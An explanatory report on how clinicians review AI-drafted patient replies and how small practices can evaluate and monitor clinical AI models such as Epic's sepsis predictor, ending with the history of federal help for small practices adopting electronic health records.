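Careful review can use up the time that the AI was meant to save. Let W be the time it takes to write a reply from scratch and C the time to read and check a draft. Some share p of the drafts needs editing, which takes an extra time T, and the doctor discards another share q and writes those replies herself. Using drafts takes longer than writing when:

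C + pT + qW > W

In Sharma and colleagues' study, ophthalmologists took 52 seconds on average to write an answer themselves and 28 seconds to review an AI draft and make any edits. But they edited only 34 of the 144 drafts, and those took 50 seconds each. Almost all the time saved came from the drafts they left unchanged, which took about 21 seconds each. Some of those drafts contained advice that the doctor would not have given. One ophthalmologist said he would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left a draft that said one week because it was "not completely wrong".

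Savings in real inboxes are less impressive. Researchers at NYU found a saving of 20 seconds per message, according to the trade site TechTarget. That was about 7 percent of the response time, which implies that these replies took nearly five minutes each. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), an analysis of activity logs from a large New York health system, 75 health professionals used 19.4 percent of the drafts. A doctor who discards four drafts in five saves time only if checking a draft, plus any editing, takes on average less than a fifth as long as writing a reply. Dismissing bad drafts at a glance might make that possible. The New York system also drafted replies to the 80 percent of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more text to look at for no benefit.

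In July 2026, Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* announced the largest study so far of how clinicians edit AI-drafted replies, and warned that physicians may spend longer editing drafts than they would writing replies themselves. The study, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), estimated how much clinicians would edit the drafts but did not measure how long editing took. It drew on 146,000 exchanges between 10,105 patients and their clinicians at a large rural health system. Most of these exchanges trained the drafting models, and the tests used three sets of 100 to 300 messages.

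For each test message, software compared an AI draft with a clinician's reply, sentence by sentence. It estimated how much of the draft the clinician could keep and how much of her reply the draft covered, and combined the two into a single score. Clinicians could keep about 20 percent of the text in drafts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model in the test, and the drafts covered 43 percent of what they wanted to write. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the model's combined score as a 26 percent reduction in editing. When they used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the reduction was only 24 percent, so much of the remaining work reflects differences between clinicians rather than mistakes by the AI. The test predates the current models.

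Some of the differences are medically important, however. Clinicians' replies included questions about symptoms 36 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for models without special adaptation. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI's draft recommended adjusting her diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. A reviewer who checked only whether each sentence was true could have sent the AI's draft.

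Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author of the study, guesses that a draft would substantially help doctors only if they needed to edit less than 30 percent of it. Even drafts that need little editing may not save much time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians changed only about 8 percent of the text in 24 AI-drafted reports but did not report saving significant time, because they still had to verify everything. In the formula, p and T had become small but C had not. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise finds inconsistent time savings in real pilots, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Clinicians may benefit from not having to compose a reply even if it saves no time.

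### Errors that reviewers do catch

Reviewers catch some kinds of errors much better than others. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools, cites a study in which human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one AI draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the false details, and the one who did not was the least experienced. An invented splint is easy to catch because it appears in the draft and contradicts the record. The AI drafts also omitted information in six cases, but when the physicians wrote those notes by hand, they left out the same items 58 percent of the time, so the omissions were probably not very important.

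Experience also protects reviewers of medical images, though not always. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans, and the AI had wrongly marked some of them as showing an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel).

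| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, with right and wrong AI suggestions | Brain scans rated unremarkable, without AI and with a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% and 19.8% | 63.3% and 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% and 24.8% | 60.0% and 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% and 45.5% | 63.3% and 63.3% |

False findings did not sway the most experienced readers of the brain scans, but that result comes from only 30 readings. In the larger mammogram experiment, even very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. This experiment may exaggerate the problem, because the first ten suggestions were all right, to win the readers' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

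Pathologists' experience with AI advice looks less alarming. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in a tissue sample before seeing an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment about whether the share was above 25 percent. In another 29, right advice corrected a wrong judgment. The 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right, so the 7 percent understates how often experts were swayed when the advice was wrong. Still, committing to an answer first may well help reviewers assess AI advice critically. This approach would suit drafted messages less well, since a doctor who has already worked out her reply has less use for a draft.

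There is also some evidence from real practice that doctors don't copy the AI's output wholesale. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which a statistical classifier could not tell the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. This is little evidence of whether they would have caught a serious mistake, because physicians who barely looked at the chatbot's assessments would have produced the same result.

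### How much of the failure comes from small size

The physicians in the portal simulation worked for a hospital system, yet they still missed two thirds of the errors. Reviewers outside medicine also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts who checked AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44 percent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. Small size therefore can't be the main reason that case review fails. None of these experiments was designed to compare small practices with large institutions, so any additional effect of size has to be inferred from what makes reviewers better or worse.

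Workload is the most obvious reason a small practice might review AI outputs less well, but the evidence is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often people abandoned a correct judgment after getting wrong advice, though it made the resulting errors larger. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people followed a facial recognition system more when they were hurried. They did not accept significantly more of its mistakes, but it made too few to tell whether time pressure had that effect. Even if time pressure does harm review, doctors in large health systems have full inboxes too, so a small practice would be worse off only if its doctors had less time per output, which these studies don't show.

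Experience seems to help, but experienced doctors may work in practices of any size. Doctors in small practices may also know their patients better and so notice when a draft doesn't fit them, though none of the experiments measured this.

Training depends more on resources. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images and get feedback on some of them. In the images without feedback, 20 percent of the cells were cancerous. Raters missed fewer of these cancerous cells when half of the images with feedback showed cancerous cells than when 20 percent did. A similar exercise for doctors would mix known errors into practice drafts and tell the doctors immediately which errors they had missed. A large hospital could build this exercise, but a small practice would have to buy it or get it from its EHR company.

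The design of the screen could matter even more, since it affects every review. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that displaying an AI's explanations does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, so it may help to place the relevant part of the chart beside each claim.

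Software can also point to what may be missing. *CARE* (2026) tested a tool that highlights content an AI summary has left out. The flags alone covered about 57 percent of the true omissions, and clinicians working independently marked only about half of the passages the tool flagged, so the tool and clinicians could complement each other. Only three clinicians took part. Fox and colleagues, whose company sells AI evaluation, found that AI checkers did little better than chance when asked whether anything was missing from a note. Checkers did better when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but they still caught only 25 to 37 percent of the flawed notes, about as many as the physicians in the simulation.

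Large institutions have a clearer advantage in improving the drafts and the reviewer's tools. The New York system refined its instructions to the model, and use of the drafts rose from 12 to 20 percent. At Stanford, Chen and colleagues' checker performed better when it could consult similar past messages from an archive of more than 146,000 exchanges. Seegmiller and colleagues improved their drafts by training models on their own health system's messages. A three-doctor practice lacks the archive and engineers to do this. Its main disadvantage in case review is therefore likely to be a higher e in the formula and fewer aids for raising d, though its doctors may be as good as anyone else at spotting errors.

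### Nominal sign-off

Sometimes review is only nominal sign-off, where the record shows that a person approved every output, but that person did not compare the outputs with anything. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that organizations can keep human oversight in name even when reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to challenge the AI. Their perspective paper does not estimate how often this happens.

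Review can become cursory without anyone intending it. In a simulation reported in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted visit note. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would need an hour and a half to edit her notes. If her schedule leaves her half an hour, she can see fewer patients, work late, or sign most of the notes after a glance. Signing after a glance would satisfy many of the policies in Green's survey, and it could leave her liable for errors she didn't look for.

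Edits are a poor guide to whether someone actually reviewed a draft. Few edits don't necessarily mean a poor review, since Sharma and colleagues' ophthalmologists left three quarters of the drafts unchanged and still ended up with better answers than they wrote unaided. Many physicians in the portal simulation did change a faulty draft, but without fixing it. The EHR's logs are somewhat more informative. A doctor who approves a long draft two seconds after opening it can't have read it, but if she takes thirty seconds, the log doesn't show whether she thought about what she read.

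Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that users justify important decisions in their own words and that software add pauses before high-impact actions. These measures would make approving outputs without checking them more tedious, but they would also increase the checking time C, so a practice would have time to use them for medication changes but not for every reply about an appointment.

Planting errors among the real drafts would be a more direct test, but it takes a fair number of planted errors to learn much. If a doctor catches 3 out of 10, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. Someone also has to write the errors, keep them secret from the reviewers and make sure none goes out by accident. In a practice of three doctors, that person would probably be one of the reviewers.

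## Monitoring whether an AI system works locally

Planted errors can show how well a doctor checks drafts, but judging whether the practice's risk score works for its own patients requires looking at many outputs together. If the software gives a patient a 10 percent risk of hospitalization, the score could be right whether or not she is hospitalized. To judge the score, someone has to find many patients who scored around 10 percent and check whether about one in ten of them were hospitalized.

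### Why a model can work on average and fail at one site

Developers fit a predictive model to past records, so it reflects which recorded facts were associated with the outcome at the places that supplied the records. Its accuracy elsewhere depends on whether the same associations hold there. They can differ even within one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* examines sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, across nine services of a single hospital. In the emergency department, 95.1 percent of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 37.7 percent in intensive care. Part of that gap may come from smaller patient numbers, which make significance harder to reach, but only one variable, a blood test for lactate, was consistently associated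 with sepsis in all nine services.

Equipment and record-keeping vary too. A model that relies on a blood test has little information until the lab returns the result, and some labs are slower than others. Hospitals may also bill for the same illness under different codes, which matters if the developer used billing codes to determine which patients had the illness.

A model that works at a site can later stop working there. A researcher quoted in Scientific American believes that several medical algorithms, including one at Penn Medicine, became less accurate during the pandemic, and that many institutions do not routinely monitor theirs.

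A doctor who reviews her own cases would have trouble noticing any of this. Suppose she sees ten patients a year who develop some condition, and the developer says the model flags 80 percent of such patients. She should expect two misses a year. But even if the developer's figure is right, she will see four or more misses in about one year out of eight by chance, so a bad year is weak evidence that the model has a problem. Misses are also easy to overlook because they produce no alert to review.

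### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's sepsis model is the best-known case of an AI system performing worse at a hospital than its developer reported. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company had built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes, and hospitals could set it to alert staff when the score was high.

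Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalizations at their own institution (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

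Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations. The model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67 percent, even though it issued alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalizations. About 12 percent of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis. Most of the patients with sepsis it found were already getting treatment. The model identified only 183 whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time.

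University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains why the figures differed. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and discarded scores generated after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to a health system or its patients.

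The model also used antibiotics as an input. A score that rises because the doctor has just ordered antibiotics looks right to anyone who opens the chart later, but it gives the doctor no new information. Reviewing charts one by one could therefore have made the model seem better than it was. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a later test at two county emergency departments, where the model flagged 14.7 percent of sepsis cases with a median warning time of zero minutes.

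Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic responded to the Michigan study by saying a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false positives. It would reduce them, but it would also have missed more than 67 percent of the sepsis cases.

Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that each customer can tune on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four large health systems. It outperformed the first version at every site, but its performance varied a lot between sites.

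| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, second version | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which it catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis, at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases with onset in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases in the first hour with no blood count, so no reliable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

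The second row shows the risk of copying another hospital's settings. Michigan would have caught far fewer than 60 percent of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14.

The model did worst at the two sites that were purely large academic centers, perhaps because their patients are more complex and more of them develop sepsis after admission, when it is harder to predict. A model therefore won't necessarily do worse at a small hospital than at a large academic center. However, all four sites had tuned the model on their own records, so the study doesn't show how it performs without local tuning.

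The correction also spread slowly. By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organizations still used the first.

### The steps of a local evaluation

The first step is to decide what counts as the outcome and how to score the model against it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. It found 5,832 sepsis cases under a definition common in research, 3,881 under the CDC's and 2,366 under one based on a Medicare quality measure. On the same encounters, the model's AUC was 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively.

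A model's measured performance also depends on the unit of analysis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 when each hospitalization counts once and 0.62 when every individual prediction counts. An evaluator should pick the unit that matches how staff use the model. If a nurse responds to each alert, the lower figure is closer to her experience.

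Next, the deployer collects the model's outputs and the true outcomes. The deployer has to save each score when the model produces it, because a score recalculated later may include information that wasn't available when the model was used. Saving scores can be difficult even for a well-equipped institution. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) describes a Stanford team's audit of an Epic model that estimates the risk of dying within a year. Epic's software calculated the scores daily, but the team could not retrieve past scores and had to work from a snapshot taken on a single day.

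Lu and colleagues made their audit much faster by asking doctors whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within one or two years, instead of waiting to see who died. But a doctor's expectation is an imperfect substitute for an outcome. In earlier studies, the share of deaths that doctors anticipated this way ranged from 12 to 93 percent.

The evaluator can then estimate the model's sensitivity, positive predictive value and calibration. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are true cases. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. A simple measure is the number of observed cases divided by the number the model predicted, which should be close to 1.

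In Stanford's primary care clinics, the model flagged 25 of the 68 patients whose death would not have surprised their doctors, a sensitivity of 37 percent. The model's predicted risks added up to 16.4 deaths, so the ratio of the doctors' count to the model's was 4.1. Some of that gap arises because the doctors considered deaths within two years, while the model predicted deaths within one. Among hospitalized cancer patients, where both covered one year, the ratio was still 3.0.

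The evaluator should repeat these estimates for different groups of patients. In the cancer ward, the model flagged 28 of 105 high-risk patients. It flagged only 2 of the 22 who were Hispanic with their race recorded as "Other", and none of the 13 men in that group. Many other groups had fewer than ten patients to measure, too few for any conclusion.

The deployer also has to choose the score at which staff should act, which depends on how many patients they can handle as well as on accuracy. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 would have caught 82 percent of sepsis cases under the research definition, but staff would have had to evaluate about nine patients for each true case. In an older study, *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis*, an emergency department aimed to catch 80 percent of cases but accepted a threshold that caught 76 percent,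 because an earlier tool had raised so many false alarms that clinicians stopped paying attention.

A second kind of threshold concerns the model's performance. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) recommends that health systems decide before deployment how much decline or how many errors will trigger action. It also recommends planning how to pause the tool and how staff will work without it.

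Finally, the deployer repeats the evaluation, particularly after a software update or a change in its patient population. Dutta and colleagues recalculated the model's accuracy every week for five and a half months and found no drift. They could do this because they had thousands of encounters a week.

### How much data it takes

Small deployers usually lack the patients for this procedure, which more money wouldn't fix. The number of true cases needed to estimate a sensitivity with 95 percent confidence is approximately:

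n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected sensitivity and d is the acceptable margin of error. For a sensitivity near 80 percent and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or about 246. All of these people must have the condition, so if 2 percent of patients have it, the deployer needs records for about 12,300 patients.

| Aim | True cases | Patients, if 2% have the condition |
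|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity within 10 points | 62 | 3,100 |
| Sensitivity within 5 points | 246 | 12,300 |
| Difference between two equally large groups within 5 points | 984 (492 in each) | 49,200 |
| Sensitivity within 5 points for a group that makes up 10% of patients | 246 in that group | 123,000 |

If each doctor in the hypothetical practice has 2,000 patients, 12,300 is about six times one doctor's panel and twice the whole practice's. The three doctors together would have 120 cases, enough for a margin of error of about 7 points. They could tell a model that catches 80 percent of cases from one that catches 50 percent, but not from one that catches 75 percent. They could learn very little about how the model performs for any minority of their patients.

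Common outcomes are easier to monitor. If 8 percent of its patients go to the hospital each year, the practice has 480 cases, more than enough to estimate how well its hospitalization score works overall. But a group that makes up a tenth of the patients would have only 48 cases, for a margin of error of about 11 points. The practice would also need to learn of every hospitalization, including those at hospitals that don't share its records, and to have each patient's group recorded correctly. Even at Stanford, eight of the ten clinicians and program leads whom Lu and colleagues surveyed named poor demographic data as a barrier to routine audits.

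Small hospitals have the same problem. Mass General Brigham includes two critical access hospitals, a federal category for hospitals, usually rural, with 25 beds or fewer. By the research definition of sepsis, the two had 102 cases in 11,215 encounters. If the cases were evenly split, each hospital would need more than two years to reach 246 cases. By the Medicare-based definition, they had only 19 cases, and each would need almost twelve years. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model, and the hospital would have to start again unless it could pool its cases with other sites.

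### What one evaluation costs

Few evaluators have recorded their time in as much detail as Lu and colleagues. An audit took 115 person-hours on average, spread over 8 to 10 months. Processing and analyzing the data took 48 hours, asking doctors for their predictions took 24, organizing a gift of chocolates to encourage them to answer took another 24, and calculating the sample size took 15. The doctors' answers took only about 9 hours in total, including the time to record them.

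The team estimated that repeating an audit would take less time, 75 hours, because it had already written the code. The primary care audit, the one most relevant to a small practice, took the longest, at 145 hours the first time and 100 to repeat. These figures exclude the data warehouse, which Stanford already had. Extracting the scores took only an hour, but it required an employee with special access to the EHR.

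Lu and colleagues do not give a cost in dollars, but at an assumed $100 an hour, 115 hours would cost $11,500. A large hospital could afford that for an important tool. The Digital Medicine Society's hypothetical budget for a sepsis model has a $150,000 annual license fee and $75,000 for infrastructure in the first year, and an audit would add only about 5 percent to that total. For the three-doctor practice, which got its risk score in a routine update, $11,500 would be a new, unbudgeted expense. If its EHR came with ten such models, repeating the audit of each one every year would take 750 hours, more than a third of a full-time job.

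Evaluation rarely brings in revenue to cover its cost. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (2024) points out that AI tools themselves are usually a net new cost to a health IT budget, because insurers pay for medical care, not software licenses. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist and a co-author of the audit, asked in *Scientific American* whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20 percent.

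The staff needed are as hard to find as the money. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes the review that every AI system proposed for use at Stanford goes through. Clinicians, data scientists, IT staff, financial analysts, ethicists and administrators each assess part of the proposal. The review includes simulating whether staff would have the capacity to act on the model's output. Two of the first six proposals moved on to planning and implementation.

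Even the leaner arrangements assume specialists, and the practice has only three doctors. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes organizations that assign each model a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. *To implement health AI, first decide who's accountable* (Justice, 2025) presents the American Medical Association's advice to health systems, which starts with executive leadership and lists eight posts, from chief medical officer to general counsel.

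*Got cash for the AI babysitter?*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, as saying in 2024 that he did not believe a single American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. He was concerned with whether AI improves patients' health, which is harder to establish than whether a score is accurate. The Michigan and Mass General Brigham studies show that large systems can measure accuracy, but neither they nor the study by Wong and colleagues tested whether the sepsis model saves lives.

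### Cheaper checks and what they miss

A small deployer can monitor an AI system without running a full evaluation. Joyce and colleagues suggest that simple user feedback and periodic qualitative reviews may be enough for lower-risk tools. Several other checks take hours instead of weeks and can catch large failures, though not moderate ones.

In a silent trial, the software calculates scores but hides them from clinicians. Dutta and colleagues did this on a large scale, but a practice could run one for a month to learn how many patients the score flags and whether important inputs are missing. If the score flags 40 percent of patients, a practice with three doctors can't act on it, however accurate it is. A month is too short to learn how often the score misses hospitalizations, and the trial can't show how doctors will respond once they see the scores. The practice also needs an EHR that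 can store scores without displaying them, and whether it can do so is up to the developer.

Another check is to add up the predicted risks. If the scores of all the practice's patients add up to 300 hospitalizations in a year and 450 occur, the model is underestimating risk, because chance can't explain a gap that large. This check takes little more than a spreadsheet, but it works only if the scores are probabilities. Those from Epic's second sepsis model are not, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60 percent risk. The total can also be right even if the scores are too low for frail patients and too high for healthy ones.

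A spot audit of charts can be nearly useless or quite informative, depending on how the charts are chosen. Suppose 120 of the practice's 6,000 patients have a condition, and the model flags 600 patients but catches only 40 percent of the cases. The other 72 cases are among the 5,400 unflagged patients. A doctor who checks 50 unflagged charts at random has about an even chance of finding none of the missed cases.

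A much better check starts from patients who turned out to have the condition and looks up whether the model had flagged them beforehand. If it flagged 5 of the last 20, its true sensitivity is probably between 9 and 49 percent, and a developer's claim of 80 percent is no longer plausible. If it flagged 14 of 20, the true figure could be anywhere from 46 to 88 percent, so the doctors could rule out only very low sensitivity. For drafted replies, a random sample works better because each draft can be right or wrong by itself. If 5 percent of drafts contain errors, a careful audit of 50 has a 92 percent chance of including at least one of them.

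An incident log takes even fewer resources. Duke Health added a flag to its existing system for reporting safety events so that staff can mark when an AI tool was involved. Joyce and colleagues also suggest a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button for outputs that seem strange. A shared document would be enough for a small practice.

Reports from staff are good for detecting sudden, visible changes. In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts after nurses reported that there were too many, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The nurses noticed the problem without a statistical analysis, but their reports couldn't show whether the model had become less accurate or the hospital had more very sick patients.

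Logs are much less useful for detecting failures that nobody notices. Joyce and colleagues note that patients often don't know that an AI tool played a part in their care, and that staff may not know either or may attribute a harm to something else. If the tool makes the same error consistently, people may never recognize it as an incident. An empty log could therefore mean that the tool works well or that nobody is reporting its failures.

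Software can do some of the monitoring. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* describes a monitor for a tool that detects bleeding in brain scans. The monitor compares the tool's result with those of five independent models, and disagreement suggests that the result needs a closer look. This works without waiting for true outcomes, which makes it attractive for a site with few cases. It can't catch errors that the tool and all five models share, and a small deployer would have to get the five models from someone else.

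All of these checks are more useful if the practice writes down in advance what result would make it stop using the model. For example, it could stop if the model had flagged fewer than 12 of the last 20 patients who turned out to have the condition. If the true sensitivity is still the 80 percent the developer promised, the practice would stop by mistake in only about one in a hundred such checks. If sensitivity has fallen to 50 percent, the practice would stop about three times in four. But if it has fallen to 70 percent, the practice would stop only about one time in nine, and would probably go on using a model that misses 30 percent of patients with the condition instead of the promised 20 percent. If the practice can't switch the score off, the doctors can at least agree to ignore it.

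## How small medical practices adopted electronic records

A small practice has trouble monitoring AI partly because it sees too few patients and partly because it lacks time, money and skill. It cannot easily add patients, but the American government has tried once before to supply the time, money and skill that small practices needed for new software. A 2009 law offered doctors payments for adopting electronic health records and funded advisers to help small practices install and use them.

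A practice can own an EHR without using most of its functions, or use them every day without being able to tell whether the system works well, for example whether its drug warnings appear when they should. Owning, using and judging a system take different skills. Judging is the closest of the three to system monitoring, and federal policy did much less to support it than the other two.

### The gap before federal money

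Few American doctors had a capable electronic health record (EHR) system before the government intervened. *How to successfully select and implement electronic health records (EHR)* cites a national survey of 2,758 physicians in 2007 and 2008, in which 4 percent had a fully functional system and another 13 percent had a basic one. In *EMR Use by Office-based Physicians*, the National Center for Health Statistics reported that several practice characteristics were related to the use of electronic records in 2005, but only practice size had a linear relation with use.

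By 2011, 24.2 percent of physicians in practices of one or two doctors had a basic electronic health record (EHR) system, compared with 37.1 percent in groups of three to nine and 60 percent in groups of ten or more. These figures come from ECRI's *EHR Adoption Slow in Smaller Practices; CMS Incentive Payments Reach $4.4 Billion* (2012), which summarizes a study in *Health Affairs*. Location made much less difference than size. Outside metropolitan areas, 34.2 percent of physicians had a basic system, compared with 39.4 percent inside them.

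Small practices were less likely to have the money for an electronic health record system. They also needed someone to select and install it and then reorganize the practice's work around it, a need emphasized in a Commonwealth Fund summary of research on 29 early assistance programs. Practices tended to underestimate how disruptive this would be. Fifty doctors in a group can share the salary of one person hired for these tasks, while in a practice of two, one of the doctors probably has to do them between patients.

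Adoption figures also depend heavily on what counts as an EHR. In 2008, 42 percent of office-based physicians kept at least some patient records electronically, but only 17 percent had a "basic" system, which could also handle tasks such as ordering prescriptions and viewing test results. Both figures come from *Office-based Physician Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026), published by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal agency responsible for health software. In 2012, 72 percent kept some records electronically and 40 percent had a basic system, so almost half of the physicians with electronic records still lacked a basic system.

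### What the HITECH Act provided

In 2009, Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act, whose largest component was incentive payments. A physician could receive up to $44,000 over five years through Medicare, or up to $63,750 over six years through Medicaid, so a three-doctor practice could collect as much as $132,000 from Medicare. In total, the program paid hospitals, clinics and physicians more than $30 billion. *Barriers to Electronic Health Record Adoption* notes that the government later added penalties for those who did not take part.

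To earn the full payments, doctors had to show "meaningful use" of an EHR, which in its first stage meant performing a list of tasks with the system, such as ordering prescriptions, recording whether patients smoked and reporting measures of care quality. The EHR also had to be certified, so developers submitted their products to authorized testing bodies before selling them for this purpose.

Small practices also got hands-on help from 62 regional extension centers. ONC modeled them on the agricultural extension service, which had brought new methods to farmers for about a century. The centers were nonprofits, including universities, consultancies and groups that already worked on health care quality. They aimed to help at least 100,000 primary care clinicians, giving priority to practices of ten or fewer professionals, community health centers, rural clinics, public hospitals and critical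 access hospitals. *The Health IT Regional Extension Center Program* (Lynch, Kendall and colleagues) puts the budget at $720 million, a little over 2 percent of what the government spent on incentives.

Most of a center's funding depended on results. The American Institutes for Research's *Evaluation of the Regional Extension Center Program* (2016) reports that each center received $500,000 to $750,000 a year for the first two years. A center could also earn up to $5,000 per clinician, paid in stages when the clinician enrolled, when the practice adopted an EHR, and when the clinician achieved meaningful use. No payment depended on finding out whether the EHR made care in that practice better or worse.

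### What the extension centers did

A center's staff helped a practice choose an EHR, deal with the vendor, redesign its daily routines, protect patients' data and apply for the federal payments. Most advisers contacted each practice at least every two weeks, often in person. One adviser called the method "general pressure relentlessly applied". Some advisers showed the practice's staff what to do step by step, while others handed over materials and left the practice to do the work itself.

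The work required people who understood both software and clinics, and there were few of them. Program leaders were warning of a shortage before the centers were running, according to the Commonwealth Fund's summary. Many centers therefore sent teams that combined IT experts with nurses or former practice managers. They also relied on people local doctors already trusted, such as officers of the state medical society, because some doctors resented government involvement in how they practiced.

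No center could master all the EHR products its clients used. Several therefore organized meetings where practices that used the same product, or were of the same type, solved problems together. The meetings were cheap and spread knowledge that the advisers didn't have.

The centers had much less success with the companies that made the software. Many centers reported poor products and bad business practices, and vendors often ignored their attempts to build a formal relationship. Many felt they had too little influence in the market to get special consideration. Yet vendors were the most common source of help with installation. Among physicians with an EHR, 85 percent of those enrolled with a center and 89 percent of those not enrolled had received help from their vendor, and most said the help had met their needs.

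By June 2013 the centers had enrolled about 44 percent of the country's primary care clinicians, or 133,922 clinicians in nearly 30,000 practices. *Engaging Providers in Underserved Areas to Adopt Electronic Health Records* (2013) found that 56.1 percent of primary care clinicians in the most rural counties had enrolled by February 2012, compared with 37.9 percent in urban ones.

Enrolled clinicians acquired electronic health record (EHR) systems well before they met the standard for using them. In February 2012, 55 percent had an EHR in place, but only 7 percent had shown meaningful use. Sixteen months later, 86 percent had an EHR and 48 percent had shown meaningful use. Among the 48,765 clinicians in small practices, 84 percent had an EHR running by then and 52 percent had shown meaningful use, slightly more than the average for the program. In the group that included critical access hospitals,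 small rural hospitals and rural clinics, 82 percent had an EHR running but only 37 percent had shown meaningful use.

### Assisted and unassisted practices compared

Those totals can't show what the centers achieved, because EHR use was rising everywhere and some practices already had a system when they enrolled. American Institutes for Research, which evaluated the program for ONC, tried to separate the centers' effect from the general trend by comparing physicians who had enrolled with similar ones who had not. It surveyed primary care physicians in 2014, used federal payment records, and adjusted the results for differences such as practice type and share of Medicaid patients.

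| Outcome | Enrolled with a center | Not enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted an EHR in 2010 or later | 89% | 58% |
| Received a payment for meaningful use by May 2014 | 68% | 12% |
| Routinely report quality measures to agencies* | 83% | 73% |
| Routinely list patients with a given condition* | 90% | 85% |
| Found it hard to redesign workflow* | 54% | 51% |
| Found it hard to train staff* | 50% | 46% |
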